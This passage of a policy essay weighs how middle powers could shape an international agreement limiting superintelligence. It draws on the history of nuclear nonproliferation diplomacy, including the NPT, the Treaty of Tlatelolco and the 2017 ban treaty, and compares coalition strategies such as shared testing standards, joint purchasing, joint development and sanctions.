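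The United States and China were holding their own talks without other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September, the day before the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, and promised further talks on AI safety. Axios reported that after President Trump met President Xi later that week, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. These talks could reduce the danger of war or loss of control for everyone. They could also produce rules that suit the two countries and limit the rest, as middle powers found when the superpowers negotiated over nuclear weapons.

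### What countries without nuclear weapons won

In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the United Nations that governments stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He kept proposing new versions, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on 4 December 1961. Under the resolution, countries with nuclear weapons should not hand over control of them or the information needed to make them, and other countries should not make or acquire them. The United States had abstained on the 1960 version but could support the 1961 wording because its bombs in allied countries would remain under American control.

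Detailed talks began in Geneva in 1962 in a committee of 18 countries, chaired jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union. Eight members belonged to neither military bloc: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. That April, these eight proposed a compromise on a nuclear test ban, under which a commission of scientists would examine suspicious events. Both superpowers agreed to discuss it but interpreted it differently. In 1963, the superpowers and Britain met in Moscow and negotiated among themselves a narrower ban that still allowed underground tests.

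The eight had more influence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1965 they persuaded the General Assembly that the treaty should balance the duties of countries with and without nuclear weapons and be a step towards disarmament. The superpowers' joint draft of August 1967 fell short of this, and Mexico led the effort to change it. The final treaty of 1968 obliges countries with civil nuclear technology to help others develop it, and all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons also secured a conference, to be held after 25 years, to decide whether to extend the treaty.

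They did not get a deadline for disarmament or a binding promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. The world's nuclear arsenal grew from about 39,000 weapons in 1968 to more than 60,000 in 1986, and fell sharply only when Washington and Moscow both wanted cuts. India, one of the eight, refused to join the treaty.

The countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best remaining leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. In return, they received new promises, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996. Diplomats finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

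The promise on civil technology was better kept. Many countries received reactors and training, although suppliers became stricter after India's 1974 test. But in 2008 the main suppliers, at American urging, agreed to trade with India even though it had stayed outside the treaty and built a bomb. When outsiders can get such a deal, countries have less reason to join the treaty and obey its rules.

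Latin American countries did best when they made rules for their own region. They had learned from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that they could become targets in somebody else's war. In the Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in February 1967, they agreed not to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons. The treaty was to take effect once every country in the region had joined and the nuclear powers had ratified its protocols, but any country could waive these conditions and start early. Eleven had done so by 1969. Argentina, Brazil and Chile did not take part fully until 1994, and Cuba ratified in 2002.

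All five recognised nuclear powers eventually promised not to use nuclear weapons against members of the Latin American treaty. The Soviet Union was the last to do so, in 1979. The Latin American countries thus won a binding promise that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not contain. The nuclear powers gave up little by making it, since none of them had much reason to attack Latin America with nuclear weapons.

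### How much depended on the superpowers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded largely because Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Soviet Union was determined to keep them away from West Germany, and the United States became more worried about their spread after China's first test in 1964. Negotiations moved faster once Washington had given up its plan for a nuclear force with crews from NATO countries. Weaker states then had some influence because the superpowers needed their signatures. The treaty could take effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it.

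Countries without nuclear weapons have since tried to act without the superpowers. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it took effect in 2021 after 50 had ratified it. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, which shows that a treaty can reach its ratification threshold and still not work because the countries it most needs have stayed out.

This is a discouraging precedent for a ban on superintelligence. MIRI's team points out that nonproliferation keeps a technology from spreading to more countries, while its own proposal would stop anyone from creating the technology. Middle powers would be asking the superpowers to restrain themselves, which is closer to the 1968 treaty's disarmament promise than to the rest of the treaty. It helps that the superpowers do not yet have superintelligence, so they would not have to give up a weapon they already rely on.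 Both superpowers might also come to fear losing control of superintelligence.

Washington and Beijing could more easily agree that nobody else should build superintelligence than agree to limit themselves. In return, they might offer other countries medicines, ordinary AI services and a vague promise of restraint. Middle powers would have reason to ask for an agreement that expires unless they renew it. In 1995, states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, partly in return for disarmament commitments, several of which remain unmet. That experience suggests middle powers should not make an agreement on superintelligence permanent in exchange for more promises.

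### Four aims, from easiest to hardest

Shared standards for testing and reporting are the easiest commitments for a coalition to sustain. Members lose very little if the effort fails, so they can join even when success is unlikely, and a few countries can start without waiting for the rest. Britain can work with Norway on testing without signing either declaration. AI companies may welcome a common test if it saves them from passing 20 different ones. But a company could follow all these standards and still build superintelligence for one government, so the standards alone would do little to prevent sole control.

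Joint purchasing requires more of members, but they can keep the benefits for themselves. If ten governments buy chips or AI services together, a country outside the group does not get the discount. The European Union's SAFE programme, which lends money for joint arms purchases, shows that such a group can attract outsiders. AM800 CKLW's *PM Carney, von der Leyen float ‘associate member’ status at Canada-EU summit* (2026) describes Canada as the programme's only non-European partner. Britain also wanted to take part, but its talks with the EU collapsed in November 2025 over how much it should pay. A further problem for an AI buyers' group is that an American supplier, or Washington, could offer the group's largest member a better separate deal.

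Joint development is harder because members have to keep paying for years before they know whether the system will be any good. They also tend to spread the money among their own companies. At a Paris conference in early December, 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That averages roughly €100 million per project, which is far too little for a frontier model.

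In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) suggests reducing the risk of joining by having each member of his proposed alliance keep enough computing power, secure storage and skilled staff to run its essential services if the alliance collapsed. If this halved the loss from failure, from 4 to 2, joining would be worthwhile whenever success was more than 25% likely. Keeping these resources would also make leaving easier, so members might still have to pay some of the money in advance.

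Coercion would be the hardest policy for a coalition to sustain. Members would bear losses from the first day of sanctions, outsiders would share the benefit if sanctions prevented superintelligence, and both superpowers would have strong reasons to bribe or punish individual members. Tapscott, who supports a middle-power alliance, accepts that such an alliance could not force American or Chinese laboratories to stop.

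A smaller coalition might have a better chance of holding together. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could affect the supply of AI chips more than dozens of other countries combined, and each would know how much the coalition depended on it. But all four rely on American protection, and only the Netherlands had signed the September appeal when it was launched, even though the appeal was non-binding.
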